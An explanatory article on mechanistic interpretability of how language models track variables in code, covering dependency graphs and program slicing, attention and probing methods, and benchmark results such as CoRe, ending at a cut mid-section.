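# Using dependency graphs to interpret how language models track variables in generated code

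## What it means for a language model to track a variable

A computer program stores values under names, and to understand what the program does, you have to know which value a name stands for at a given line. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, face this task whenever they predict a program's output, look for a bug or continue a half-written function. Models learn their procedure for this during training rather than having engineers write it, so researchers have to find it afterwards in millions or billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks in this way, from their components. When the model is processing code, researchers have an unusual aid in the program's dependency graph, a directed graph that links each value or statement to those it depends on. They can derive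 this graph from the program and compare it with what happens inside the model.

The following program has five assignments and a query.

```
b = 8
c = 3
q = b
d = c
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z, so z is the queried variable. Line 5 sets z to the value of q, line 3 sets q to the value of b, and line 1 sets b to 8, so z is 8. The path z → q → b → 8 is a reference chain. The 8 at its end is the root value, and each assignment along the way is a hop, so z is three hops from its value. The chain comes from Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), who trained a small model on programs of this form in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*

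Each step back along the chain follows a data dependence, in which one statement uses a value that another statement set. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) calls the line that defines a variable the parent line of the line that uses it. Line 3 is the parent line of line 5 because line 5 uses the value that line 3 set. Line 1 is the parent line of line 3 for the same reason.

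Lines 2 and 4 form a separate chain, d → c → 3. This is a distractor chain because z would still be 8 if the 3 were changed to a 7 or if both lines were deleted. A distractor can also branch off the chain that determines z. An extra line `e = q` would set e to 8, the same value as z, but z would not depend on e.

The example is also simple because it assigns each variable only once. If a later line set `b` to 5, `z` would remain 8, because line 3 had already copied the old value. Graphs of real code have to account for reassignments, conditions and loops.

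### Two kinds of generated code

In this research, "generated code" can mean either programs that a random generator samples for an experiment or code that a language model writes.

The running example is a sampled program. Wu and Geiger's team built the generator, which produces programs of 16 assignments and a query, with single letters as variables and single digits as values. Each assignment has a 30% chance of using a digit. Otherwise it uses a variable from an earlier line, and the generator favours variables already at the end of a long chain. The resulting programs do nothing useful, but the experimenter knows every dependence, can change one digit and leave the rest alone, and can be sure that a name like `q` gives no hint of its value.

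Model-written code is now common. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Such code has functions, loops and library calls, and its names are usually descriptive. A variable called `total` probably holds a sum, and a model may infer this from the name without tracing how the code computes the value.

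Variable names affect models' answers. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, took a short function that solves a programming-contest problem and renamed its variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, which left the shape of the dependency graph unchanged. SemCoder, a model trained for code, had predicted the original function's output correctly and with sound reasoning, but it got the renamed version wrong. Results from random programs therefore apply to tracing references with most other clues removed. Whether the same mechanism operates in code that a model writes has to be tested separately.

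### How a transformer processes the program

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, the units of text it works on. Commercial models use tokens of varying length, often whole words or parts of words, but Wu and colleagues' small model treats every character as a token. Each assignment is therefore four tokens (a variable, an equals sign, a variable or digit, and a line break), and the program above has 23.

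The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

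A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first, and they copy information from one token position to another. If x[j] is the residual stream at position j, the output of one head at position i is

```
output[i] = W_O · ( sum over j ≤ i of  A[i, j] · W_V · x[j] )
```

A[i, j] is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly position i reads from position j, and the weights for each i add up to 1. The matrix W_V determines what the head takes from each position it reads, and W_O determines how it writes the result into the residual stream at i. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it takes and how it writes the result. A large weight from line 3 to line 1 shows where a head is reading, but not whether it copies the value 8, the name b or something else.

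The heads are followed by the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. At the colon that ends the program, a model that answers correctly gives the token `8` a higher logit than `3` or any other token.

The condition j ≤ i in the formula is the left-to-right rule. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the heads at any position can read that position and everything before it, but nothing after it. In `b = 8` the name precedes the number, so the vector at `b` can never contain the 8. The earliest position that can hold the fact that b is 8 is that of the `8` itself, once a head there has read the name two tokens back. The query comes last, so the vectors for lines 1 to 5 cannot reflect the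 fact that the query is for z rather than d.

The model could still arrive at the answer in several ways. It might copy the value forward along the chain, from the `8` on line 1 to the `b` on line 3, then to the `q` on line 5, and finally to the query. Or the value might stay on line 1 while the query position traces the chain backwards, finding from line 5 that z comes from q and from line 3 that q comes from b, and only then fetching the 8. Both routes follow the edges of the dependency graph, in opposite directions, and both need several layers because all the heads in a layer read the previous layer's output. But a head might instead copy the number on line 1 directly to the colon, in which case nothing inside the model would correspond to the edges z → q and q → b.

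The central question is whether an edge in the program's dependency graph corresponds to a movement of information inside the model. The question is clearest when the model has to give the value as its next token, as in the experiments by Wu's and Jin's groups, because it then has to resolve the whole chain of dependencies in a single run. A model that writes out its working first can put "q is 8" into the text and read it back later, so part of the tracking happens in the text it generates.

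### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose a model is given the program and outputs 8. This could support three claims of increasing strength, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The weakest is that the output is correct. A stronger claim is that the model represents the dependency internally, meaning that some vector inside it encodes that z leads back to b, or that the final value is 8. The strongest is that the model outputs 8 because of that information, and would output something else if the information were different.

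A correct answer is weak evidence that a model traced the variable. In this program, a model would also answer 8 if it copied the constant on line 1, picked the larger of the two constants, or gave the root value of the longest chain. Small changes to the program distinguish some of these procedures from real tracing.

| Procedure | Original program, query z | Same program, query d | Lines 1 and 2 swapped, query z |
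|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reference chain | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Copy the constant on line 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Pick the larger constant | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Use the root of the longest chain | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Models do learn these shortcuts. In early experiments by Wu and colleagues, simpler ways of sampling programs let models succeed by relying on the longest chain, so the final generator also produces long distractor chains. Even then, the trained model learned the first-line shortcut. A large and varied set of programs can expose every shortcut in the table, but no set can show whether the model carried the value forward or traced backwards from the query, because both methods always give the same answer.

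Even the strongest current models do not always answer correctly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 on long sequences of randomly sampled updates. All four did well when the updates set variables to constants. When the updates incremented or swapped variables, accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

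A model can also predict a program's final output correctly but get its intermediate values wrong. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models on 400 cases, drawn mostly from contest programs, asking either for the final output or for the values of several variables partway through. On the longer inputs, the best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, got 77.0% of final outputs right but only 65.5% of the variable states inside a loop. So in at least 46 of the 400 cases, it gave the right output and the wrong intermediate values. Some of that gap may come from having to give several values at once in a fixed format, so the gap is weak evidence that the model reached those outputs without tracking the variables.

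To find out what information a model's hidden vectors contain, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property from those vectors. A probe can recover a variable's value even when the model doesn't use that information to answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that set one key to a word such as "apple", later set another key to "banana", and then asked for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word in trials with 256 tokens of filler text, a probe on its last layer recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

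In the opposite case, which is more troublesome for interpretation, the model answers correctly and a probe finds the expected intermediate values, but the model does not use them in the expected way. Darade and Thorat (2026) report an example from arithmetic in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained small transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder modulo B. The models were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B held out from training. Linear probes could read the quotient almost perfectly at the position of the token for D, but this does not show that the model computes the quotient there and passes it on to the answer.

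Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the answer positions read from the D position with what they would have read there in a run on a different problem. If this route carried the quotient, changing N or B alone should have changed the answer, but it never did. Changing D alone switched the answer to that of the other problem 99.84% of the time. So the route carried D and not the quotient, although the quotient was plainly readable at the D position. This shows that inferring "uses" from "contains" can be wrong even when the model is almost always right and the expected algorithm is known exactly. The result covers one route in small models trained on a single task, and it does not show that probes usually mislead.

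Activation patching applies the same kind of intervention to the program at the start. Researchers make a counterfactual program, a copy with a single controlled change, here `b = 5` on line 1. They run the model on it, save the vector at the `q` on line 5, and insert that vector into a run on the original program. If the answer changes from 8 to 5, the vector at line 5 carried the value and the model used it. If the answer stays 8, the value reached the colon some other way, perhaps straight from line 1, or had already left line 5 by the patched layer. Researchers therefore repeat the test across layers and positions before they draw any path through the model.

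## Building and drawing a program's dependency graph

One pass from top to bottom is enough to build the dependency graph of a program that contains only assignments. The algorithm keeps a table of each variable's latest definition, which is the line that most recently assigned it.

```
latest = {}                  # variable name → node of its latest definition

for each line i of the form "x = expression":
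    create the node x_i
    for each variable v in the expression:
        add an edge from x_i to latest[v]
    latest[x] = x_i

to answer a query for z:
    start at latest[z] and follow the edges until a node has none
```

Each node pairs a variable with the line that sets it. *CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models can identify dependencies, numbers variables the same way. In the program from the previous section, lines 1 and 2 assign constants, so b₁ and c₂ have no outgoing edges. Line 3 reads b, whose latest definition is b₁, so the algorithm adds the edge q₃ → b₁. Lines 4 and 5 add d₄ → c₂ and z₅ → q₃. A query for z starts at z₅ and follows the edges through q₃ to b₁, where b is set to 8. This path skips lines 2 and 4, which form the distractor chain.

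On each pass through the loop, the algorithm must look up the variables on the right side of an assignment before it updates the table, because in `x = x + 1` the x on the right is the old one. If an expression contains two variables, as in `x = a + b`, the node gets two edges, so the walk back from a query branches and collects a set of lines rather than a single chain.

Reassignment is the reason for numbering the nodes.

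```
x = 1
y = x
x = 2
```

The algorithm creates nodes x₁, y₂ and x₃, with one edge, y₂ → x₁. A query for y leads to 1 and a query for x leads to 2, matching the program's behavior. If x had a single node, both constants would be attached to it, and tracing back from y would reach 1 and 2 with no way to choose between them. If line 3 were `x = y`, the single-node graph would contain a cycle, x → y → x, although the program has no loop.

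The edges here run from a value to whatever it depends on. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Agrawal and Horgan, 1990) uses the same direction, but Xie and colleagues point the edges the other way, in the direction the value flows. Anyone overlaying a graph on a model's attention should check which way its edges point.

### Branches, loops, calls and aliases

Once a program has branches, a variable can have more than one latest definition. Agrawal and Horgan give an example, written here in Python style, where f1, g1 and the rest stand for arbitrary functions.

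```
1   x = read()
2   if x < 0:
3       y = f1(x)
4       z = g1(x)
    else:
5       if x == 0:
6           y = f2(x)
7           z = g2(x)
        else:
8           y = f3(x)
9           z = g3(x)
10  write(y)
11  write(z)
```

Line 10 reads `y`, and any of lines 3, 6 and 8 could have set it. The table therefore has to hold a set of definitions for each name and merge the sets where branches meet. In general, a use depends on a definition if some path through the program leads from the definition to the use without reassigning the variable. A loop adds a path from the bottom of its body back to the top, so the analysis has to repeat until the sets stop growing. A line such as `total = total + n` inside a loop then depends on itself as well as on the line that set `total` before the loop. Such dependencies create cycles in the graph, so we have to record visited nodes during the walk back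 from a query.

Data dependences do not account for why line 3 ran and line 6 did not. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren (1987) put data and control dependences into one structure, which they describe in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*. They wanted it for compilers. Their definition of control dependence relies on a relation called post-dominance: Y post-dominates X if every path from X to the end of the program goes through Y. Y is control dependent on X if

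1. some path leads from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node in between, and
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

Put less formally, one exit from X always leads to Y and the other may avoid it. Line 3 is control dependent on the test in line 2. Line 6 is control dependent on line 5, which is control dependent on line 2. Line 10 depends on neither test because it runs whatever x is. In simple code like this, control dependence follows the indentation. An early return breaks this pattern, because every line after `if n == 0: return` runs only when the test fails, even though those lines aren't indented under it.

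Control dependences matter for variable tracking because a value can depend on a variable that no assignment copies. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then sets y to 0 if x is 0, and to 1 otherwise. The data dependences from y lead only to the constant 0, but changing x to 3 would make y equal to 1. Xie and colleagues use the term information flow for influence through data dependences, control dependences or both.

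Walking back from a variable along both kinds of edge gives its backward slice, the set of statements that could affect it. For y at line 10, the slice is lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice by program behaviour, without using a graph. Given a statement and some variables, together called the slicing criterion, a slice is any program made by deleting statements such that those variables still take the same values at that point. Weiser's method computes slices from the variables each statement uses and the variables it changes. In the same year, *The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment* (Ottenstein and Ottenstein, 1984) showed that the graph makes slicing possible in linear time.

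Weiser also proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because doing so would sometimes require deciding whether an arbitrary piece of code ever finishes running, which is the halting problem. Practical slicers therefore keep statements that might matter, including some that don't.

Function calls are another source of false dependencies. Suppose a program contains `a = inc(1)` and `b = inc(2)`. Tracing dependencies back from `b` leads into the body of `inc` and to its parameter. Unless the trace is restricted to the call it came through, it continues to the arguments of both calls, so `b` appears to depend on the 1. In *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, Horwitz, Reps and Binkley identify this calling-context problem as the main difficulty in slicing across functions. They solve it by adding edges that summarise how each call's result depends on its arguments.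 If a called function's source is missing, Weiser's method has to assume that the call reads and changes every variable outside the function that it can access.

Aliases cause the opposite error, a missing edge.

```
a = [1]
b = a
b.append(2)
```

After line 3, `a` contains 1 and 2, although only line 1 assigns to `a`. A table indexed by name misses this change, so the analysis must first determine that both names refer to the same list. Ferrante and colleagues regarded pointers as the greatest problem of this kind. In C a pointer can refer to anything, and in the worst case the analysis has to treat every object as a possible alias of every other. Ferrante and colleagues also treated an assignment to one array element as an assignment to the whole array, unless analyzing the indices more closely ruled that out. A read of `a[1]` can then appear to depend on an earlier `a[0] = 5`.

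### Static and dynamic graphs

The graphs so far are static, so they include every dependence that could arise on some input. A dynamic graph records only the dependences that arose in one run. Korel and Laski's *Dynamic Program Slicing* (1988) defined slices for a single run, and Agrawal and Horgan made them more precise in a paper with the same title. When x is -1 in the program above, line 3 is the only assignment to y that runs, so the slice for y shrinks from six lines to three (lines 1, 2 and 3).

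In a loop, the same line can depend on different statements in different passes. Another of Agrawal and Horgan's programs reads a number on each pass, sets y with one formula if the number is negative and another if it is not, then computes z from y. On the inputs -4, 3 and -2, the line that computes z depends on the first formula in passes one and three, and on the second formula in pass two. If the graph has only one node for that line, it contains both edges, and the final z seems to depend on both formulas. Agrawal and Horgan therefore create a new node each time a statement runs, much as each definition of the reassigned x got its own node. The graph can then grow with the length of the run, so they also describe a reduced version that reuses a node when its dependencies are the same.

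Which graph to compare with a language model depends on the prompt. For programs that contain only assignments, the static and dynamic graphs are identical. If the prompt contains a function and its arguments, there is one run, and the dynamic graph better shows where the value came from. If the prompt contains a function without arguments, as when someone asks a model to look for bugs, only the static graph exists.

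Dynamic graphs have a blind spot that matters for experiments with counterfactual programs.

```
x = 0
y = 1
if x == 1:
    y = 2
```

In this run, y gets its value from line 2, which does not depend on x, so the dynamic slice for y omits x. But changing x to 1 makes y equal 2. It is therefore sensible for a model to read x before answering, though a score based on the dynamic graph would count this as a mistake. The static graph contains the missing path, which runs from y to line 4, then to the test, then to x.

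### Tools that draw the graph

The Program Graph Visualizer draws a sampled program as an interactive directed graph, and a shuffle function brings up another. It is part of Variable Scope, the website that accompanies Wu, Geiger and Millière's experiment on a small transformer. A viewer can count the hops from the queried variable to its root value and see the surrounding distractor chains, which gives a rough idea of how hard the program is. The graph shows only the program's structure, and other tools on the site are for checking whether the model follows its edges.

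*The Debugging Book*, an online textbook, includes a dynamic slicer for Python. It rewrites a function to record every read and write of a variable, then runs the function. At each write, the slicer links the variable being set to the most recent write of each variable the line has just read. This applies the algorithm from the start of this section while the program runs. The slicer draws data dependences as solid lines and control dependences as dashed lines.

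One of the book's examples is a faulty function, `middle`, which should return the middle of three numbers but returns 1 instead of 2 for `middle(2, 1, 3)`. In the drawing, a solid line connects the parameter y to the return value, showing which variable the function returned. Dashed lines lead back from the return value through the three conditions that led to it, `x < z`, `x < y` and `y < z`. The slicer works on model-written code as long as the code runs and has one statement per line. It identifies each node by variable and line, so all passes through a loop share nodes. The drawing can therefore mix dependences from different passes, which Agrawal and Horgan wanted to avoid.

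Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) used an older kind of drawing in *GraphCodeBERT*. They parsed functions in six programming languages and made a node for every occurrence of a variable, including occurrences that only read it. Edges show where each value comes from. In their example function, x has four nodes, and the edges show that the x in `return x` can get its value from the second or third node but not the first. The graph was part of the model's input. During training, they blocked attention between variable nodes unless a data-flow edge joined them, and they trained the model to predict hidden edges. Attention along those edges is therefore partly built into GraphCodeBERT, whereas the other models in this research receive only text.

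For real code in several languages, researchers can use Joern, a program-analysis platform whose original purpose includes finding security flaws. It builds a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax tree, its control flow and its dependences. Course slides from UQAM, a university in Montreal, give the formal definition. The nodes are those of the syntax tree, and the edges are the union

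```
E = E_syntax ∪ E_control-flow ∪ E_dependence
```

In this definition, each data-dependence edge carries the name of the variable involved, and each control-dependence edge carries the outcome of the test, true or false. The full graph is crowded even for a short function, but the export command described in Joern's *Exporting Graphs* can also draw the data dependences, the control dependences or the program dependence graph separately. Joern can also follow data from one function into another. According to Joern's *CPG Slicing*, it follows data for up to 20 steps by default, so a missing link may only mean that the chain is longer.

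Joern can analyze code without running or building it, which helps with isolated files and fragments. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) used Joern in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* to label the roles of variables, such as accumulating a total, across 126,926 source files.

### Matching nodes to tokens

To compare a dependency graph with a language model's token positions, a researcher must first decide which tokens represent each node. Finding the tokens for a given occurrence of a variable is easy, because a parser locates each occurrence in the text, the tokenizer gives the span of text that each token covers, and the researcher pairs those that overlap. It is harder to choose which occurrence should represent the node.

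In the running example, the edge z₅ → q₃ connects z on line 5, which uses q, to the definition of q on line 3, `q = b`. Under the left-to-right rule, the vector at the q on line 3 cannot contain where q's value comes from, because b comes after it, but the vectors at the b and at the line break can. A researcher who checks only the obvious match for the edge, attention from the q on line 5 to the q on line 3, could conclude that the edge is missing from a model that follows it perfectly.

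Vasson and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in five pretrained models. They trained linear probes to detect a variable's role, then tested whether a probe scored the original program higher than a copy edited to remove that role. Guessing would succeed half the time. At one of the layers they examined, probes that read the variable's own name succeeded in 49.5% to 59.4% of pairs, depending on the model. With the same models and programs, probes that read the end of the statement succeeded in 79.0% to 91.5%. A negative result at a variable's name is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

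Guo and colleagues linked each node to the token that names the variable. This was safe for GraphCodeBERT, which attends in both directions and so can store information about `b` at the `q` before it. The choice does not carry over to left-to-right models, because they process `q` without access to the later `b`.

A node can correspond to several tokens, whether it stands for a name such as `total_count` or for a whole line. An edge between a line of 12 tokens and a line of 9, for example, corresponds to 108 attention weights, which the researcher has to reduce to one number. A sum favours long lines, a mean can hide one strong link among many weak ones, and a maximum can pick up a link between two commas. Because of this choice, two studies can disagree even if they start from the same graph and attention map.

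Loops are harder to match to attention. In a dynamic graph, a line that runs ten times produces ten nodes, but it appears in the prompt only once, so all ten nodes match the same tokens. And if the first line of a loop uses a value that the last line set on the previous pass, the edge leads from an earlier line to a later one. Attention heads in a left-to-right model cannot read later tokens, so this edge cannot appear as attention from the use to the definition, however well the model handles the loop. The model can only combine the two lines at a later position.

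### Asking a model to name the dependencies

The simplest comparison is to ask the model which dependencies a program has and check its answer against the graph, without looking at tokens. CoRe, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, does this with 12,553 tasks based on 180 functions, 60 each in C/C++, Java and Python. The functions come from programming contests and similar collections, so they are neither random samples nor code that a model wrote for the test. Each is 21 to 100 lines long and calls only library functions. A static analysis tool produced the initial labels, two of the researchers checked them by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

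In one type of question, the model must determine whether one variable or line depends on another. If its answer is yes, it must also give a trace, the sequence of direct dependencies that connects the two. In the other type, the model must list everything that a given variable or line depends on. Xie and colleagues tested ten models on a subset of 1,584 tasks. The first three rows of the table give the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed dependencies. The other rows give the percentage of traces or lists that were entirely correct.

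| Task | Relation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a dependency exist? | Data | 88.5 | 93.2 | 63.2–84.7 |
| | Control | 92.5 | 92.1 | 70.3–92.3 |
| | Information flow | 94.8 | 92.1 | 69.5–84.1 |
| Give the trace | Data | 90.4 | 86.2 | 39.5–70.4 |
| | Control | 92.3 | 77.5 | 27.8–66.8 |
| | Information flow | 68.7 | 52.4 | 16.0–42.3 |
| List every source | Data | 49.4 | 41.9 | 3.0–38.9 |
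| | Control | 75.7 | 70.9 | 5.4–61.8 |
| | Information flow | 26.7 | 15.6 | 1.6–8.9 |

The other eight were Claude 3.7, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. All ten are several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the scores are a 2025 baseline, and current models would probably score far higher.

The low scores for listing sources exaggerate how often the models misjudge individual sources, because a variable had 17.0 information-flow sources on average and one omission or false entry makes the whole list wrong. If a model handled each of 17 sources correctly 92.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get about 27% of lists right, close to Gemini's score. The traces are better evidence of a real weakness. Most of the models could often tell that two variables were connected but not trace the connection correctly,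 and a model can sometimes guess that a connection exists from names and layout.

A correct trace does not show how the same model finds a variable's value when it must output that value as its next token. Six of the ten models were reasoning models, which can work through the program in text before naming a dependency.

Xie and colleagues also examined what makes the tasks harder. The rate of correct traces fell by 8.9% to 15.8% between the shortest and longest functions, but by 24.4% to 44.6% as the number of conditions and loops rose. The direction of the dependency had the largest effect. When the source stood below the line that depended on it, as happens in loops, F1 scores for detecting the dependency fell by up to 49.5%, with the largest drop in Claude 3.7. They attribute this to a bias towards left-to-right reasoning. The attention rule may contribute, since a model cannot follow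 these edges directly from the use to the definition, but the benchmark tested only answers, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from others, such as a shortage of similar examples in training.

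## Comparing attention maps with dependency edges

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers which path it took through a program, so they also compare the program's dependency edges with the model's attention maps. An attention map is the table of weights A[i, j] for one head. The program's graph gives a similar table, with a 1 wherever one token depends on another and a 0 elsewhere, and researchers measure how far the two tables agree. Most of this work used published functions written by people, rather than either kind of generated code.

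### Turning attention into a graph

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, follow a procedure that earlier studies had also used:

1. Merge sub-tokens. Where the tokenizer has split a name such as `total_count`, they average the weights of the pieces.
2. Apply a threshold. Every weight above it becomes an edge, and the rest disappear.
3. Compare these edges with the program's edges, treating the program's graph as the correct answer.

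Averaging attention over the tokens in a variable name penalises names that split into many tokens. If a head puts a total weight of 0.6 on a three-token name, the average is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 removes the edge.

Three numbers then measure the agreement:

```
precision = correct edges drawn / all edges drawn
recall    = correct edges drawn / all edges in the program
F-score   = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
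```

In the running example, each line is one node. The query on line 6 reads z, so the program has four edges: 6 → 5, 5 → 3, 3 → 1 and 4 → 2. Suppose one head has five weights above the threshold.

| Edge | In the program | Drawn from attention |
|---|---|---|
| 6 → 5 (query reads z) | yes | yes |
| 5 → 3 (z reads q) | yes | yes |
| 3 → 1 (q reads b) | yes | no |
| 4 → 2 (d reads c) | yes | yes |
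| 5 → 4 | no | yes |
| 3 → 2 | no | yes |

Three of the five drawn edges are correct, so precision is 0.60. They cover three of the program's four edges, so recall is 0.75, and the F-score is 0.67. Each edge counts equally in these scores, but some edges matter more for this query. The head missed 3 → 1, so the path from the query stops at q before reaching the 8. A head that missed 4 → 2 instead would get the same F-score with the whole reference chain intact.

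Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Here it is three, because two edges must be removed and one added. Anand and colleagues divide this by the number of nodes, which gives 0.5, and lower is better. They count each added or removed edge as 1 and any other operation as 0. Taken literally, this means that swapping nodes doesn't increase the distance, so a graph with the right shape could score well even if it linked the wrong variables.

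An F-score of 0.67 is easy to reach by luck on a program this short. There are 15 ways to link a line to an earlier one, and five links chosen at random include at least three of the four correct ones about one time in 13. CodeBERT, an early model for code that reads in both directions, has 12 layers of 12 heads. If five links were chosen at random for each of the 144 heads, about 11 heads would score at least 0.67. The best head's score therefore means little unless it is measured on many programs, preferably ones that weren't used to pick the head.

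### Early scores for syntax and data flow

The first scores of this kind for code measured syntax. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, ran CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on 5,000 code snippets and counted two tokens as related if they had the same parent in the program's syntax tree. This criterion relates z to q in `z = q`, but it doesn't relate the q on line 5 to the q on line 3, as a data dependence would.

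Wan and colleagues counted attention weights above 0.3 as strong links and left out heads with fewer than 100 of them. In CodeBERT's best head, 67.25% of the strong links joined related tokens, compared with 59% in GraphCodeBERT's best head. Wan and colleagues concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers. But these percentages measure precision, the share of strong links that were correct, so a head could score 67% while covering very few of the relations in the program.

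Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CAT-probing*, wanted a score that counts missed relations too. They added data-flow edges to the syntax tree and measured the distance between two tokens as the shortest path between them. They also removed types of token that rarely receive much attention. Their score is

```
CAT-score = pairs with high attention AND a short distance
            / pairs with high attention OR a short distance
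```

For the edges in the table above, this ratio would be 3/6, or 0.50. GraphCodeBERT scored higher than CodeBERT, which scored higher than RoBERTa, a similar model for ordinary text. The three models ranked in the same order on Chen and colleagues' test of code summarisation. A fourth model, UniXcoder, did not fit this pattern, and Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to its mixture of training modes.

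Wan and colleagues found their best heads in the deeper layers, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the CAT-score generally fell with depth, but the two groups measured different things. Wan's group took the best head and ignored attention to the special tokens that frame the input. Chen's group averaged all 12 heads in each layer and attributed the decline to attention gathering on special tokens. Averaging can also hide a specialised head. If one head puts a weight of 0.9 on the right token and the other 11 put nothing there, the average is only 0.075.

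Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, ran a more practical test by using the attention graph in place of a program graph. For each pair of tokens, they took the largest attention weight from any head in the last layer of CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. They used these weights to build a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects every token without a cycle. They then added links between neighbouring tokens and gave the resulting graph to a separate model that finds and repairs uses of the wrong variable.

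With a hand-designed program graph, that model located and repaired 78.18% of the bugs. The figure was 77.33% with CodeBERT's graph, 77.81% with GraphCodeBERT's, and 72.12% with only the links between neighbours. The attention graphs contained many data-flow edges, such as links from a variable to the place where the program last wrote it, but did poorly on control flow. So attention in these models holds information about data flow that another model can use. The experiment does not test whether CodeBERT itself uses that information.

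### What a threshold leaves out

Anand and colleagues argue that scoring choices misled earlier researchers. They used 3,000 Python functions to test models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards.

Anand and colleagues first criticize the threshold of 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of attention values. In the five models they give figures for, only 0.08% to 0.22% of values exceeded it. A low percentage is expected, because the weights from each token add up to 1 and at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a function of 400 tokens, that is at most 0.75% of the values. Their preferred threshold, 0.05, still discards over 98%. Low recall is a better argument against 0.3, because the strong links were mostly correct but covered only a small part of the program's syntax.

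They also object to choosing heads by precision. Neighbouring tokens in code are nearly always syntactically related unless a line break separates them, so a head that attends only to the next token has high precision. In layer 9 of CodeBERT, the head with the best precision mostly attended to the next token, while the head with the best F-score also linked tokens further apart. This may not explain Wan and colleagues' result, because they say they did not count adjacent tokens as related.

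Several rules can fit the same attention map. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes an attempt to write a short program that predicts each head's attention pattern, scored by overlap. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the program that fitted best was written for a different head. A good match between an attention map and a dependency graph is similarly weak evidence until simpler rules have been tested on the same map.

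Anand and colleagues selected the best head in each layer at a threshold of 0.05, where most heads had their highest F-score for syntax. These heads recovered 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow edges. They conclude that attention does not encode most of the relations in code. This conclusion is stronger than their results support, because each recall figure describes a single head. Other heads may encode the edges that the best one misses, which would be plausible in a model that follows a reference chain over several layers.

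A threshold of 0.05 is also too low for short sampled programs, which need a higher one or a score that doesn't use a threshold. The running example has only 23 tokens. If a left-to-right head spread its attention evenly, every available token would get a weight above 0.05 at each of the first 19 positions, so the threshold would keep every possible edge there.

Attention maps matched relations between keywords and variables worst. Adding these relations to the syntax graph made the edit distance per node 1.5 to 2 times as large. In one example, the keyword `if` attended to the `is` in its condition but not to the variable `ignore`. Anand and colleagues argue that models with this gap cannot work out which branch of a program will run, which would be a serious obstacle to following control dependences. But the vector at `is` may already contain information about `ignore`, in which case `if`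 can get it from there without attending to `ignore` directly.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones. CodeGen, the 3.7-billion-parameter model, showed almost no code relations in its deeper layers. Anand and colleagues suspect that large models rely on memorised code and shortcuts. However, size may not be the cause, because CodeGen, unlike CodeBERT, processes code only from left to right and so cannot link a token to a later one.

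The study's own test of hidden vectors gives another reason for doubt. The test grouped pairs of variable-token vectors into clusters by whether a data-flow edge joined the tokens and, if so, which type, then checked where new pairs fell. In the last layers of eight models, 84% to 94% of the pairs with an edge fell into the right cluster. For CodeGen, the figures were 86% and 92% for the two types of edge. So CodeGen's hidden vectors contained information about data flow that its attention maps hardly showed.

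The same test often reported an edge where there was none, classifying only 57% to 71% of the pairs without an edge correctly. It was also poor at predicting the distance between a keyword and a variable in the syntax tree. At the largest distance, its accuracy was 41% to 60%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. In seven of the eight models, the three data-flow labels needed more than three clusters. Anand and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not store the information linearly, so a linear probe could miss some of it.

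Variable names make all of these data-flow results harder to interpret. Many of the edges join two occurrences of the same variable, and an attention head can find those edges just by matching names.

```
x = 1
y = x
x = 2
w = x
```

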